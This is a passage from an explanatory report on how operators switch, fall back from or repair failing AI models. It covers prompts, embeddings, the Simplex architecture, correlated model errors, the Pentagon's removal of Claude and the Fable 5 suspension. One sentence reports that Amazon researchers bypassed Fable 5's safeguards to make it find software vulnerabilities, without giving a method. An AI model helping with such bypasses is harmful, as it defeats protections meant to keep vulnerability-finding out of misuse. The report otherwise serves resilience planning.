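People who get many false alarms may stop responding to them. Sepsis alerts warn about patients rather than failing models, but they show how many false alarms staff can face. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports six false alerts for every true one at the chosen threshold. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues found that staff using Epic's newer model would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis arising within the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours, which reduces their number but does not make them more accurate.

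A threshold that works in one place may also be wrong in another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with the newer model, the University of Michigan would have to raise an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold, it would have fewer false alerts but miss many more patients with sepsis.

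## Making the model replaceable

The second premise of the case for agility is that people can switch models quickly once they decide to. The hospital network in the exposure-time example needed ten minutes, which is realistic for sending triage notes to a different model but too short if the new model can't yet do the old one's job. Over months of use, people fit prompts, software, stored data and working habits to one model, and they may have to refit all of these before a replacement works properly.

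### Prompts, output formats and tool calls

The triage network's prompt has probably gained a sentence for each mistake the staff noticed, such as a reminder that a normal temperature doesn't rule out infection in patients over 80. Some of these sentences correct a tendency that only the old model had, and they may do nothing for a new model or push its rankings too far the other way. The prompt will always depend on the model, so the network can keep a separate prompt file for each model and save the cases that led to each sentence. Those cases form a task-specific test set that engineers can run on any candidate model.

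Output formats cause trouble when another program reads the model's answer. If that program accepts only a single digit from 1 to 5, an answer of "Level 2" may stop it. Engineers can prevent this with a schema, which is an exact description of the permitted answer, and software that rejects everything else. A schema doesn't catch a change in what a number means. Suppose the model also gives a confidence score, and the software sends every case below 0.7 to a doctor. If the old model scored 1,000 of 10,000 daily cases below 0.7 and the new one scores only 200 below it, doctors will review 800 fewer cases a day, although every answer fits the schema. Engineers have to set the threshold again using labelled cases.

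A tool call is a model's request for the surrounding software to do something, such as fetch a patient's list of medicines. Suppliers use different formats for these requests. A translation layer can convert one format into another, but it can't make two models equally likely to call a tool. If the old model looked up the medicines of nearly every elderly patient and the new one does so only when the note mentions a drug, some rankings will get worse without any error appearing in the log. Tests therefore need to check which tools the model called as well as its final answer. Where a lookup is always necessary, the harness can do it before calling the model, so that the lookup no longer depends on the model.

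### Stored embeddings

The network may also want its model to see similar past cases. An embedding model turns each old note into a list of numbers, say 1,000 of them, so that notes with similar meanings get similar lists. The software stores these lists, converts each new note in the same way, and retrieves the old notes with the highest cosine similarity:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

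Here u and v are two lists, u · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |u|, the length of u, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones.

These comparisons mean something only within one embedding model. A second model could represent every note exactly as the first does, but with all its axes rotated at random. Any two lists from the second model would have the same similarity as the corresponding two from the first, so each model would work equally well alone. But the similarity between a list from one model and a list from the other would be more or less random, typically within a few hundredths of zero. The software would retrieve irrelevant cases without reporting a fault, and the triage model would base its ranking on them.

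To change embedding models, the network has to re-embed its whole archive. At 500 notes a second, 20 million notes take about 11 hours. Engineers can build the new index beside the old one, switch over when it is complete, and keep the old index for rollback. Re-embedding requires the original text, so an operator who stored only the embeddings cannot change models. The embedding model is usually separate from the one that writes answers, so the network can replace its triage model without changing the index as long as the embedding model stays available.

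### Training data, memory and safety filters

Operators have to repeat fine-tuning for each new model, but they can reuse the examples if they have kept them along with the training settings. They should also record which labels the old model wrote, so that they can avoid training the new model on its mistakes.

Agents often keep notes between sessions, and these are easiest to move to a new model if they are plain text in a database that the operator controls. But moving the notes can also pass on the old model's errors. If a failing triage agent has noted that patients from a certain clinic usually exaggerate their symptoms, its replacement will read the note and may act on it. Engineers can delete the notes written after the failure began if every note is labeled with its date and model version.

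Suppliers run many of the safety filters that check a model's inputs and outputs, and these filters change when the model does. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters that passed queries on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but it meant that an application calling Fable 5 was already getting some of its answers from Opus 4.8.

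The filters also affected privacy. GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, offers models from several suppliers. In *Claude Fable 5 is generally available for GitHub Copilot*, GitHub (2026) explained that Anthropic kept Fable 5 prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to operate the filters, while the other Claude models in Copilot ran under an agreement to retain nothing. A hospital that had promised patients that no outside firm would store their notes could not have moved to Fable 5, however well the model performed. Operators can run their own filter in front of any model, but they need to test whether it catches each new model's typical faults.

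### Staff, contracts and approvals

Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, studies automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* she worries that this risk rises slightly just after a switch, because staff keep checking for the old model's errors while the new one makes different ones. People with the most customised workflows have the most to relearn. Kahn is predicting this effect and has not measured it, but the precautions take little effort. The network can keep a list of each model's known faults, and nurses can occasionally work with the fallback so that they know its faults before they need it.

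Contracts and rules can forbid a switch that is technically easy. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to check constraints such as promises to customers, limits on data handling, validation procedures and sector regulations before they send work to another model. An operator can do most of this in advance by signing with a second supplier and having the second model approved while the first still works. The approval covers a particular version, though, so somebody may have to repeat the review each time the supplier replaces it.

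### What a portable design costs

In LeadDev's *AI models can disappear overnight* (2026), Sara Landi Tortoli, founder of the consulting firm Polyweb, advises engineers to make the harness independent of the model by designing the tools, memory, permissions, prompts, routing and evaluations separately and plugging in the model last. The article cites an analysis of Claude Code which found that 1.6% of the code was AI decision logic and the rest was infrastructure. That figure is weak evidence that the infrastructure would work with another model, because code that manages a model's context or recovers from its errors can be closely fitted to that model's behaviour.

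In the triage network, the application could send every note to a fixed name, "triage-main". A settings file outside the code would link that name to an exact model version, a prompt and a schema, so engineers could change the model by editing one entry instead of releasing new software. A model registry would record every version the network has used, with its test results, its approvals and the systems that rely on it, so staff could look up what will break when a supplier withdraws a model.

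Pinning a system to an exact model version stops a supplier's update from changing it unannounced, but the supplier can still retire that version. On 31 July 2026, in *Upcoming August 2026 model deprecations in GitHub Copilot*, GitHub (2026) gave users about a month's notice that it would remove six models from Copilot and suggested replacements for each. It offered users of Claude Opus 4.5 a choice of three later Opus models, but directed users of Gemini 3.1 Pro to a model from Google's lighter Flash line. Pinned systems therefore still need occasional planned switches, which also serve as rehearsals, in line with Adam Langley's advice to keep one joint well oiled. The network could also run one ward on its fallback for a day each month to measure how long the change takes and reveal any unrecorded dependencies.

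A common layer reduces accuracy if it restricts the application to features that all models share. One model may accept much longer patient records than the others, or always return answers that fit a schema, and an application written for the shared minimum can't use either feature. Suppose this raises the triage network's normal error rate from 0.1% to 0.12%. The network then makes 2 extra errors a day, or 730 a year. If the layer shortens a switch by 8 days during a failure that adds 90 errors a day, it prevents 720 errors. On these figures, the layer prevents about as many errors as it adds only if the model fails this way about once a year.

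The network can avoid most of that loss by standardising only the inputs and outputs and letting each model use its own prompt and features. But it then has more to maintain. Twelve tasks on two models require 24 prompts, each with its own tests, and the 12 for the spare model will become outdated unless someone runs them regularly.

### IBM's experiments on tuning prompts

Software that could rewrite prompts for a new model would remove one of the slowest steps in switching models. Ueno and colleagues tried three ways of tuning prompts, mainly on IBM's language model Granite 13B.

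The first was prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a set of "virtual tokens" to place before the user's text. Ueno and colleagues trained 100 of them to summarise dialogues, once with 250 examples and once with 9,950. The loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the desired ones, fell slowly with the small set and quickly with the large one. They concluded that the method suits teams that already have plenty of data. Because each run made 20 passes through its data, the larger set also provided about 40 times as much training, so we can't tell whether the loss fell faster because the examples were more varied or because there was more training. Virtual tokens are even less portable than a written prompt, because they are numbers that work only with the model they were trained on. Each new model needs a new set.

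The second method was automatic prompt engineering, in which a language model writes the prompts. Ueno and colleagues got it to work but could not produce prompts significantly better than those people had written. They suspect that the instructions for writing prompts also need adapting to each model, just as the prompts do. For agility, though, an automatic prompt that was only as good as a human one could save days of rewriting during a failure if it were ready within an hour. Ueno and colleagues don't report how close the automatic prompts came to the human ones or how long they took to produce.

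The third method, few-shot learning, puts worked examples into the prompt. A few examples reduced the loss of the untuned model, but too many raised it again. In models that had already undergone prompt tuning, adding examples tended to make the results worse, probably because the prompts no longer resembled the ones used in tuning. Ueno and colleagues therefore advise settling the written prompt first and tuning afterwards. They also advise against combining prompt tuning with retrieval, which inserts different documents into every prompt. That advice would rule out prompt tuning for a triage system that inserts each patient's records.

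None of these experiments moves a prompt from one model to another, so none measures how much quality is lost in a switch. Ueno and colleagues leave compatibility between models to future work. To measure the loss, a team would need three scores on the same test set: the old model with its own prompt, the new model with the old prompt, and the new model with a prompt rewritten for it. If the scores were 95%, 91% and 96%, the new model would do 5 points worse with the old prompt than with the rewritten one, and the team would know that rewriting was worth the time. For an agent, the scores would have to cover whole tasks, since a small change in how often the model calls a tool can add up over many steps.

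### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 the department had a dispute with Anthropic over the terms of use. It wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* reports both sides' reasons. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said he could not risk a model that might stop working mid-mission. A Pentagon spokesman denied that the department wanted either of the excluded uses. Anthropic argued that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that some uses of AI can undermine democratic values.

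Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that on 27 February President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and he allowed six months to phase out its products. Anthropic sued. MeriTalk reports that a federal judge in California sided with the company in August over the government's broader restrictions, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation in September by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

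When the order came, Claude was the only frontier model (one of the most capable models available) on the Pentagon's classified networks. A defense official told Defense One that Claude was the easiest to deploy on Amazon's cloud, which provides the largest share of the department's cloud computing. The other suppliers had closer ties to other clouds. People familiar with the dispute expected replacing Claude to take at least three months, perhaps more than twelve. Operators would have to reconfigure the data they fed into the model and repeat the validation process for the replacement.

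The first steps were fast. OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. A source close to Palantir, which hosts Claude on those networks, told Scientific American that "it's simple to swap out the models and to install new ones".

Adapting the systems built around the model was much slower. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets, relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. A source told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Developers expected to lose the agents they had made to search large amounts of data, and some staff went back to searching by hand in Excel.

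Some of the delay was deliberate. Staff told Reuters that colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they preferred Claude or were still building workflows with it. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline. The department also had to order its contractors to find out and report how much they relied on Anthropic, information that a complete registry would already have contained.

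By 1 May the department had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies for its classified systems. It was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). It was also slow to add models to its unclassified portal, GenAI.mil. In February a defense official told Defense One that more frontier models would be widely available there before summer, but Grok and ChatGPT did not arrive until 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

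Accounts of the last stage conflict. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago". In October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. But in the BBC's report, carried by Prensa Libre, several people familiar with the matter said the military had still been using Claude the week before, and various sources described Claude as built into Maven. Michael had reason to present the move as going well, and the BBC's sources, some of them contractors and former officials, may not have known the state of every system. On either account, the department missed its deadline at the end of August, and the BBC could not establish why.

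There is equally little evidence about the quality of the substitutes. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. A contractor had told Reuters in the spring that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Neither offered measurements. Michael did agree with advocates of portability that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute.

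The removal took a little over seven months, but replacing Claude could have taken the Pentagon a very different amount of time if the model had begun to fail. The removal order wasn't a response to worse answers from Claude, and staff could keep using it in the meantime. A dangerous fault would have given officials more reason to hurry, and they might have shortened the reviews. It would also have forced them to choose between a faulty model and no model while they worked. If the triage network needed 210 days to replace its failing model, it would make 18,900 extra errors by leaving the model in place, or 4,200 by using its simpler fallback. Where approvals are this slow, having an approved fallback helps far more than being able to install new models quickly.

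### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, a US export-control order required the company to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, while its other models stayed available.

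The government acted on national security grounds after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and that the order lacked a transparent process. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), access returned on the company's own platforms from 1 July and on other clouds slightly later.

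Companies that resell access to models removed Fable 5 quickly. GitHub suspended it across Copilot on 12 June and left the other Claude models in place. Amazon's cloud service revoked access in every region and told customers they could continue with Opus 4.8, according to a copy of its notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

The effect on a customer's system depended on whether anyone had arranged a fallback. Cosmic, which sells a content-management system with AI agents, had kept the choice of model in a setting outside the code. Spiro (2026), in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back*, says the company rerouted every agent from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 automatically and without downtime. This claim comes from a vendor advertising its product, and Spiro does not compare the agents' work before and after.

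Netlify, a web-hosting company, also offers its customers a common gateway to AI models. About 11 hours after the order, it reported that requests to Fable 5 through the gateway were failing, according to a copy of its incident notice in Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). A common interface makes it easier to call a different model, but somebody still has to choose one and specify when the software should use it.

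Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5* collected accounts from users. Suvrankar Datta's health-AI laboratory at Ashoka University had planned to test Fable 5 on its own medical benchmarks, but dropped the plan and returned to Opus 4.8, which it had already evaluated. Aditya Verma of Astroyogi said his company already sent different tasks to different suppliers and kept switching between them. Akshat Jain, who founded a property-technology startup, thought it was lucky that the ban came after three days, because after a month people would have built workflows and budgets around the model.

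Jain's remark explains why this case is weak evidence about replacing a long-established model. Most customers had relied on something else until that week, and their old prompts and tests still existed, so for them the switch was close to a rollback. The case does show that such a switch can take hours or less when a familiar model from the same supplier remains available. The order also did not follow from any decline in Fable 5's performance, so nobody had to find a substitute without the same fault. If they had, Opus 4.8 might not have qualified, because in Anthropic's own tests it found the same vulnerabilities that had prompted the order.

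A fallback from the same supplier is also exposed to that supplier's outages. On 23 June, while Fable 5 was still suspended, several of Anthropic's remaining models had elevated errors, according to The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026). Nothing indicates that the suspension caused them. Cosmic's automatic rule, which picks the best available model from the same supplier, would not by itself have protected a customer from such errors.

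Going back to Fable 5 in July meant switching models again. Cosmic left rerouted agents on Opus 4.8 until customers changed the setting themselves. The restored model behaved differently because Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained of tighter limits on coding and on basic biology questions. A customer who had pinned Fable 5 by name and reused June's test results would have missed the change in behavior.

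## What to switch to when a model fails

The third premise of the case for agility is that a replacement is ready and does not have the same fault. These two conditions are often hard to meet together, because the replacements an operator can switch to fastest, such as last month's version of the same model, are usually the most similar to the main model and so likely to get the same cases wrong.

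### Six kinds of fallback

The table gives rough judgements of six fallbacks for the hospital network, assuming that it has prepared each one in advance.

| Fallback | Time to switch | Loss of quality | Cost of keeping it ready | Failures it may share with the main model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | Minutes | Usually small | Low: storage, plus the old prompt and settings | Any flaw older than the last update, and unfamiliar patients |
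| Smaller model | Minutes | Moderate, mostly on hard cases | Low to moderate: its own prompt and tests | Gaps in the training data, especially if both come from one supplier |
| Another supplier's model | Minutes | Small to moderate | High: a second contract, prompt and approval | Unfamiliar patients and misleading notes, but not the first supplier's outages |
| Fixed rules | Seconds | Large on unusual cases | Low, if someone keeps the rules current | Wrong inputs from the harness, and changes in the right answers |
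| A nurse | Minutes to days | Small if practised, but slower | High: pay and training | Patients whose condition nobody could yet recognise |
| Refusing the task | Seconds | Total | Low, if the work can wait | None, but the work remains undone |

Fixed rules are the fallback that differs most from a language model. A rule might score each patient's pulse and blood oxygen and send the patients with the highest scores to a doctor, and no supplier's update could change it. It would still fail in the virus example, because those patients arrive with mild symptoms and would score as healthy.

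Refusal works where stopping is safe. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a railway system around Gothenburg that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red whenever their results differed. An emergency department can't stop seeing patients, but it can stop using the model for some of them. If 300 of the network's 10,000 daily patients have a fever and a cough, the network could send only those patients to nurses. At five minutes each, that adds 25 hours of work a day. But the network would have to know which symptoms mark the affected patients, and early in an outbreak it might not.

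### Hot, warm and cold standby

A hot standby runs all the time beside the main model. In the triage network, it would rank every patient, but the software would ignore its rankings until someone switched over. Switching would take seconds. A warm standby is already installed and approved but processes only occasional test cases, and switching to it takes minutes. A cold standby is a set of stored files that engineers must install, connect and check, which may take hours or days.

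A hot standby can cost as much to run as the main model. A cold one costs almost nothing to keep, but an expired password or a changed record format may stop it from working when someone needs it. At 90 extra errors a day, a two-day cold start would mean 180 extra errors for the network. A hot standby would prevent less than one error compared with a ten-minute warm start.

A moving machine can tolerate much less delay. Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018) study computers that recover from unknown faults by restarting completely, which is close to a cold start. They design a controller that keeps the machine within safe limits as long as it can update the motors at least once after every restart. Engineers can accept the interruption because they have already worked out what the machine will do during the restart.

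### The Simplex architecture

Some systems meet the third premise almost completely by pairing a simple controller that engineers have proven safe with a capable one whose safety nobody can prove. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. It was a tool for agility from the start, because its early users wanted to test new controllers on dangerous equipment and update control software while it was running.

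*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. A fast, complicated program sorts the list first. A small verified program allows it to move items but not to add, change or delete any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever fast program the operator installs, so the operator can replace that program without first testing it for correctness.

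A single steering command can't be checked for correctness the way a sorted list can. In Sha's solution for vehicles and aircraft, the system carries out a command, even a potentially poor one, if the simple controller could still recover afterward. It rejects the command if the controller might not recover.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built such a system to balance a rod upright on a motor-driven arm. It works as follows:

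1. A neural network with 769 parameters calculates the motor's voltage from four numbers: the angles and speeds of the rod and the arm.
2. A simple formula, the safe controller, can also calculate the voltage. It brings the rod back upright from any position that is not too far gone.
3. Before running the system, the engineers estimate the recoverable region, the set of states from which the safe controller can still succeed. They describe it by xᵀPx < 1, where x holds the four numbers and P is a matrix they found by optimisation.
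4. Every two milliseconds, a monitor calculates xᵀPx, which is 0 when the rod is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region. If the value reaches 1, or if the network's answer is late, the safe controller takes over.
5. The neural network gets control back only when the value falls below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds prevents rapid switching back and forth.

When someone pushed the rod hard in one experiment, the neural network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the safe controller, which steadied the rod, and the network then resumed control. One bad command could still, in principle, carry the rod past the point of recovery before the next check. To rule this out, the monitor would have to predict the rod's next state. Nesti and colleagues left out that step because computing time was limited, their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the problem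 had never occurred in their tests.

A cautious estimate also has a drawback. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that how freely the capable controller may act depends on how tightly engineers can certify the region. If they can certify only a small part of the truly recoverable region, the safe controller will take over when it doesn't need to.

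The safe controller does not have to match the normal controller's abilities, and for a slow vehicle it may only brake. The Boeing 777 has a better fallback, a secondary controller that, according to Sha, uses control laws developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the limits that the older laws can handle.

### Why language tasks are harder

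Simplex suits vehicles and aircraft because engineers can measure their state and have equations that predict how it will change. The triage network has no such measurements or equations for its patients. No formula can calculate from a nurse's note how close a patient is to disaster, and a wrong ranking may become irreversible when the patient goes home. The network also lacks a safe controller, since nobody has a simple program proven to rank patients correctly. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how to adapt such methods to language-model agents.

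*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a related safeguard for AI agents that change cloud infrastructure. Software can strictly enforce the approval procedure for each change, but the judgement that the change makes sense is still probabilistic.

The triage network can still use part of the design by writing a rule that sends every patient with blood oxygen below a set limit to a doctor, whatever triage level the model assigns. Engineers can prove that the software always applies this rule. But the rule protects only patients whose danger shows up in their blood oxygen, and the rest depend on how good the model and its fallback are.

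### Programs that fail together

Suppose a main model is wrong in 5% of cases and its standby in 8%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.08, or 0.4%, of cases. But if the standby fails in half of the cases that the main model gets wrong, both are wrong in 2.5% of cases, about six times as many. Testing the standby alone will not reveal the difference, because its own error rate is 8% either way.

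Whether switching helps depends on how many of the failing model's errors the fallback shares. In the exposure-time example, switching to a simpler fallback cut the extra errors from 1,440 to 740, assuming the virus did not affect the fallback. If the fallback also misranked half of the patients the main model misranked because of the virus, the total would be 1,190. If it misranked more than about 78% of them, the network would make fewer errors by keeping the failing model.

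Engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at two American universities, who each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

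The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of the tests. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 tests. Knight and Leveson found 1,255 such tests, including two in which eight programs failed. Students at both universities had made the same mistakes. For example, to check whether three points lay on a line, more than one student tested for an angle of 0 degrees and forgot that it could also be 180. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that different people go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification.

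In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They combined five agent programs, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 versions, 48 of which passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. Many agents made the same mistake about the smallest circle that encloses three points.

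The overlap varied greatly from pair to pair. Among pairs where different agent programs wrote the two versions and both versions failed some tests, 55% failed exactly the same tests, while about a third had no more overlap than chance. An operator who picked a standby from a different product could therefore get almost complete protection or none.

Ron and colleagues also had versions vote in groups of three, which reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. More than half of the original average came from one version that failed 10,469 times, so much of the gain came from outvoting that version. Voting requires all three versions to run on every case, whereas a standby has to take over alone.

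Even with careful testing, it is hard to prove that two programs fail independently. If each fails once in 10,000 cases and the failures are independent, both should fail together once in 100 million cases, and testers would need several hundred million cases to check. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by NASA's Butler and Finelli, concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

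### Models that fail together

Language models from different companies also tend to make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analyzed 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models' answers to a second set of 12,032. When two models both got a question in the first set wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second set, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

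Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often, but in the larger set of models, two of average accuracy that shared neither still gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. More accurate models agreed more on their errors. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

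These figures show how often comparing two models would fail to expose a shared mistake. A fallback depends instead on how often both models are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) comes closer to measuring this. It had models choose the better of two responses, so two models that were both wrong had made the same choice. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different suppliers, were right 91–93% of the time on the RewardBench benchmark. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same cases. Between frontier models and small open ones, the average was only 0.07.

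The small models look like the better standby, but they were right only 66% of the time. For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and an error correlation of ρ:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If Hossain and colleagues' averages held for a single pair, a second frontier model would repeat about 60% of the main model's errors. A small model would repeat about 45%, which is only somewhat fewer because it makes so many errors overall. On the cases that the main model gets right, the second frontier model would be wrong 3.5% of the time and the small model 33%. The small model would therefore be the worse choice to take over all the work, even though its errors are nearly independent of the main model's. It might still be useful as a second opinion.

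How much models' failures overlap depends on the task and the models. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), the correlations among five models on 500 everyday calculations ranged from 0.38 to 0.65, so each pair shared some failures but not all. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a Gemma model and a Qwen model, from different suppliers, had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. A supplier's name is thus a poor guide to a model's faults. Likely reasons, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), are that suppliers train on overlapping public text, build on common base models and test on the same benchmarks.

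Sometimes switching models would not help because every available model fails on the same task. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 suppliers, and all the models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

More often, at least one model has the right answer, but nobody knows which one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that, for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

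The triage network can estimate the overlap for its own standby by saving the main model's confirmed errors and running the standby on them. If the standby gets 100 of 200 right, it shares about half of the main model's failures, give or take 7 percentage points. This estimate applies only to kinds of failure that have already happened. A fault in the supplier's servers would not affect a model hosted elsewhere, but a new virus could affect every model trained before it appeared.

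### When a rollback does not work

A rollback works best when a recent change introduced the fault, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. It doesn't help if the old version has the same flaw.

The triage network can check for this quickly by running the old version on 50 recent errors. If it gets 45 right, the fault is probably new. If it gets only 5 right, the fault probably predates the update, or the patients have changed. Even an equally bad version would get some of the 50 right, because the sample contains only the current model's errors. So engineers also need to test the old version on cases the current model ranks correctly, since it may get some of those wrong.

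Data formats may have changed since the old version was in use. Suppose the network replaced written symptoms with numerical codes in March. February's model wasn't trained on the codes, so rolling back only the model would give it inputs it can't interpret. Engineers can avoid this by having the records link supply both formats for a month or two after the change, until they no longer expect to need the old version. They also have to check that the old version can read anything the new one has written, such as an agent's notes.

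If the world has changed, as with the virus, an old version may be worse than the current one because it lacks whatever the model has since learned about the change. Similarly, if doctors have redefined a disease, an old model will apply the old definition. A rollback can also undo a security fix and, much like a downgrade attack, expose the system to an attack its operator had already stopped.

### People as the fallback

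A nurse can look at the patient and learn things that no model can get from a note. People's mistakes may also be less alike than models'. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. That comparison does not show how many of a model's errors a person would avoid. Sha counts human operators among the components that nobody can verify, so a nurse is not a proven safe controller in the Simplex sense.

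The network may no longer have enough nurses to take over from the model. At five minutes per patient, ranking 10,000 patients a day takes about 833 hours, or 104 eight-hour shifts. Suppose the network had enough nurses for this when it introduced the model, but now keeps only 20 triage shifts a day to review difficult cases. Those nurses could rank 1,920 patients on the first day of a failure, leaving more than 8,000 unranked, and the backlog would grow even though the network had officially switched to nurses. With so few nurses, the network would do better to let a fixed rule rank everyone and have the nurses check the patients for whom the rule is least reliable.

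The remaining nurses may also have lost some of their skill. A nurse who has spent two years approving a model's rankings has had little practice making her own, and a recent recruit may have had none. If the nurses' error rate has risen above the failing model's 1%, handing them the work will increase errors.

The network can find out by having nurses rank a random sample of patients each week before they see the model's answer. A sample of 200 takes about 17 hours a week and gives the nurses regular practice. Measuring their skill this way is slow because errors are rare. Over ten weeks, nurses who are wrong 0.3% of the time would make about 6 errors, and nurses who are wrong 1% of the time would make about 20. The network therefore has to start measuring well before the model fails.

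## Repairing a model instead of replacing it

When no sound fallback exists, operators may be able to repair the failing model. Repair also lets people keep the prompts, tools and habits they have fitted to that model. But it can break things that used to work, so the fourth premise of the case for agility, that the change does less harm than it prevents, must hold for repairs too.

Chen and Das compare repairing a model to car maintenance. A repair can be anything from a quick patch to a replaced part to a rebuild of the whole model, and the model may break again later. The table lists seven repairs roughly in order of speed. The times are rough estimates for a prepared team and exclude testing.

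| Repair | Time to apply | What it can reach | How to undo it | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting access or a feature | Minutes | Any fault that affects only some users or tasks | Lift the limit | Whatever takes over the work |
| Changing the system prompt | Minutes to hours | Behaviour that instructions can steer | Restore the old text | Every task that uses the prompt |
| Updating a filter | Hours to days | Inputs or outputs that software can recognise as bad | Restore the old filter | Bad cases it misses and good cases it blocks |
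| Fine-tuning | Hours to weeks | Habits that examples can teach | Reload the old weights | The fault, general ability and unrelated behaviour |
| Editing stored facts | Hours to days | Individual facts | Reload the old weights | The fact in other wordings, related facts and general ability |
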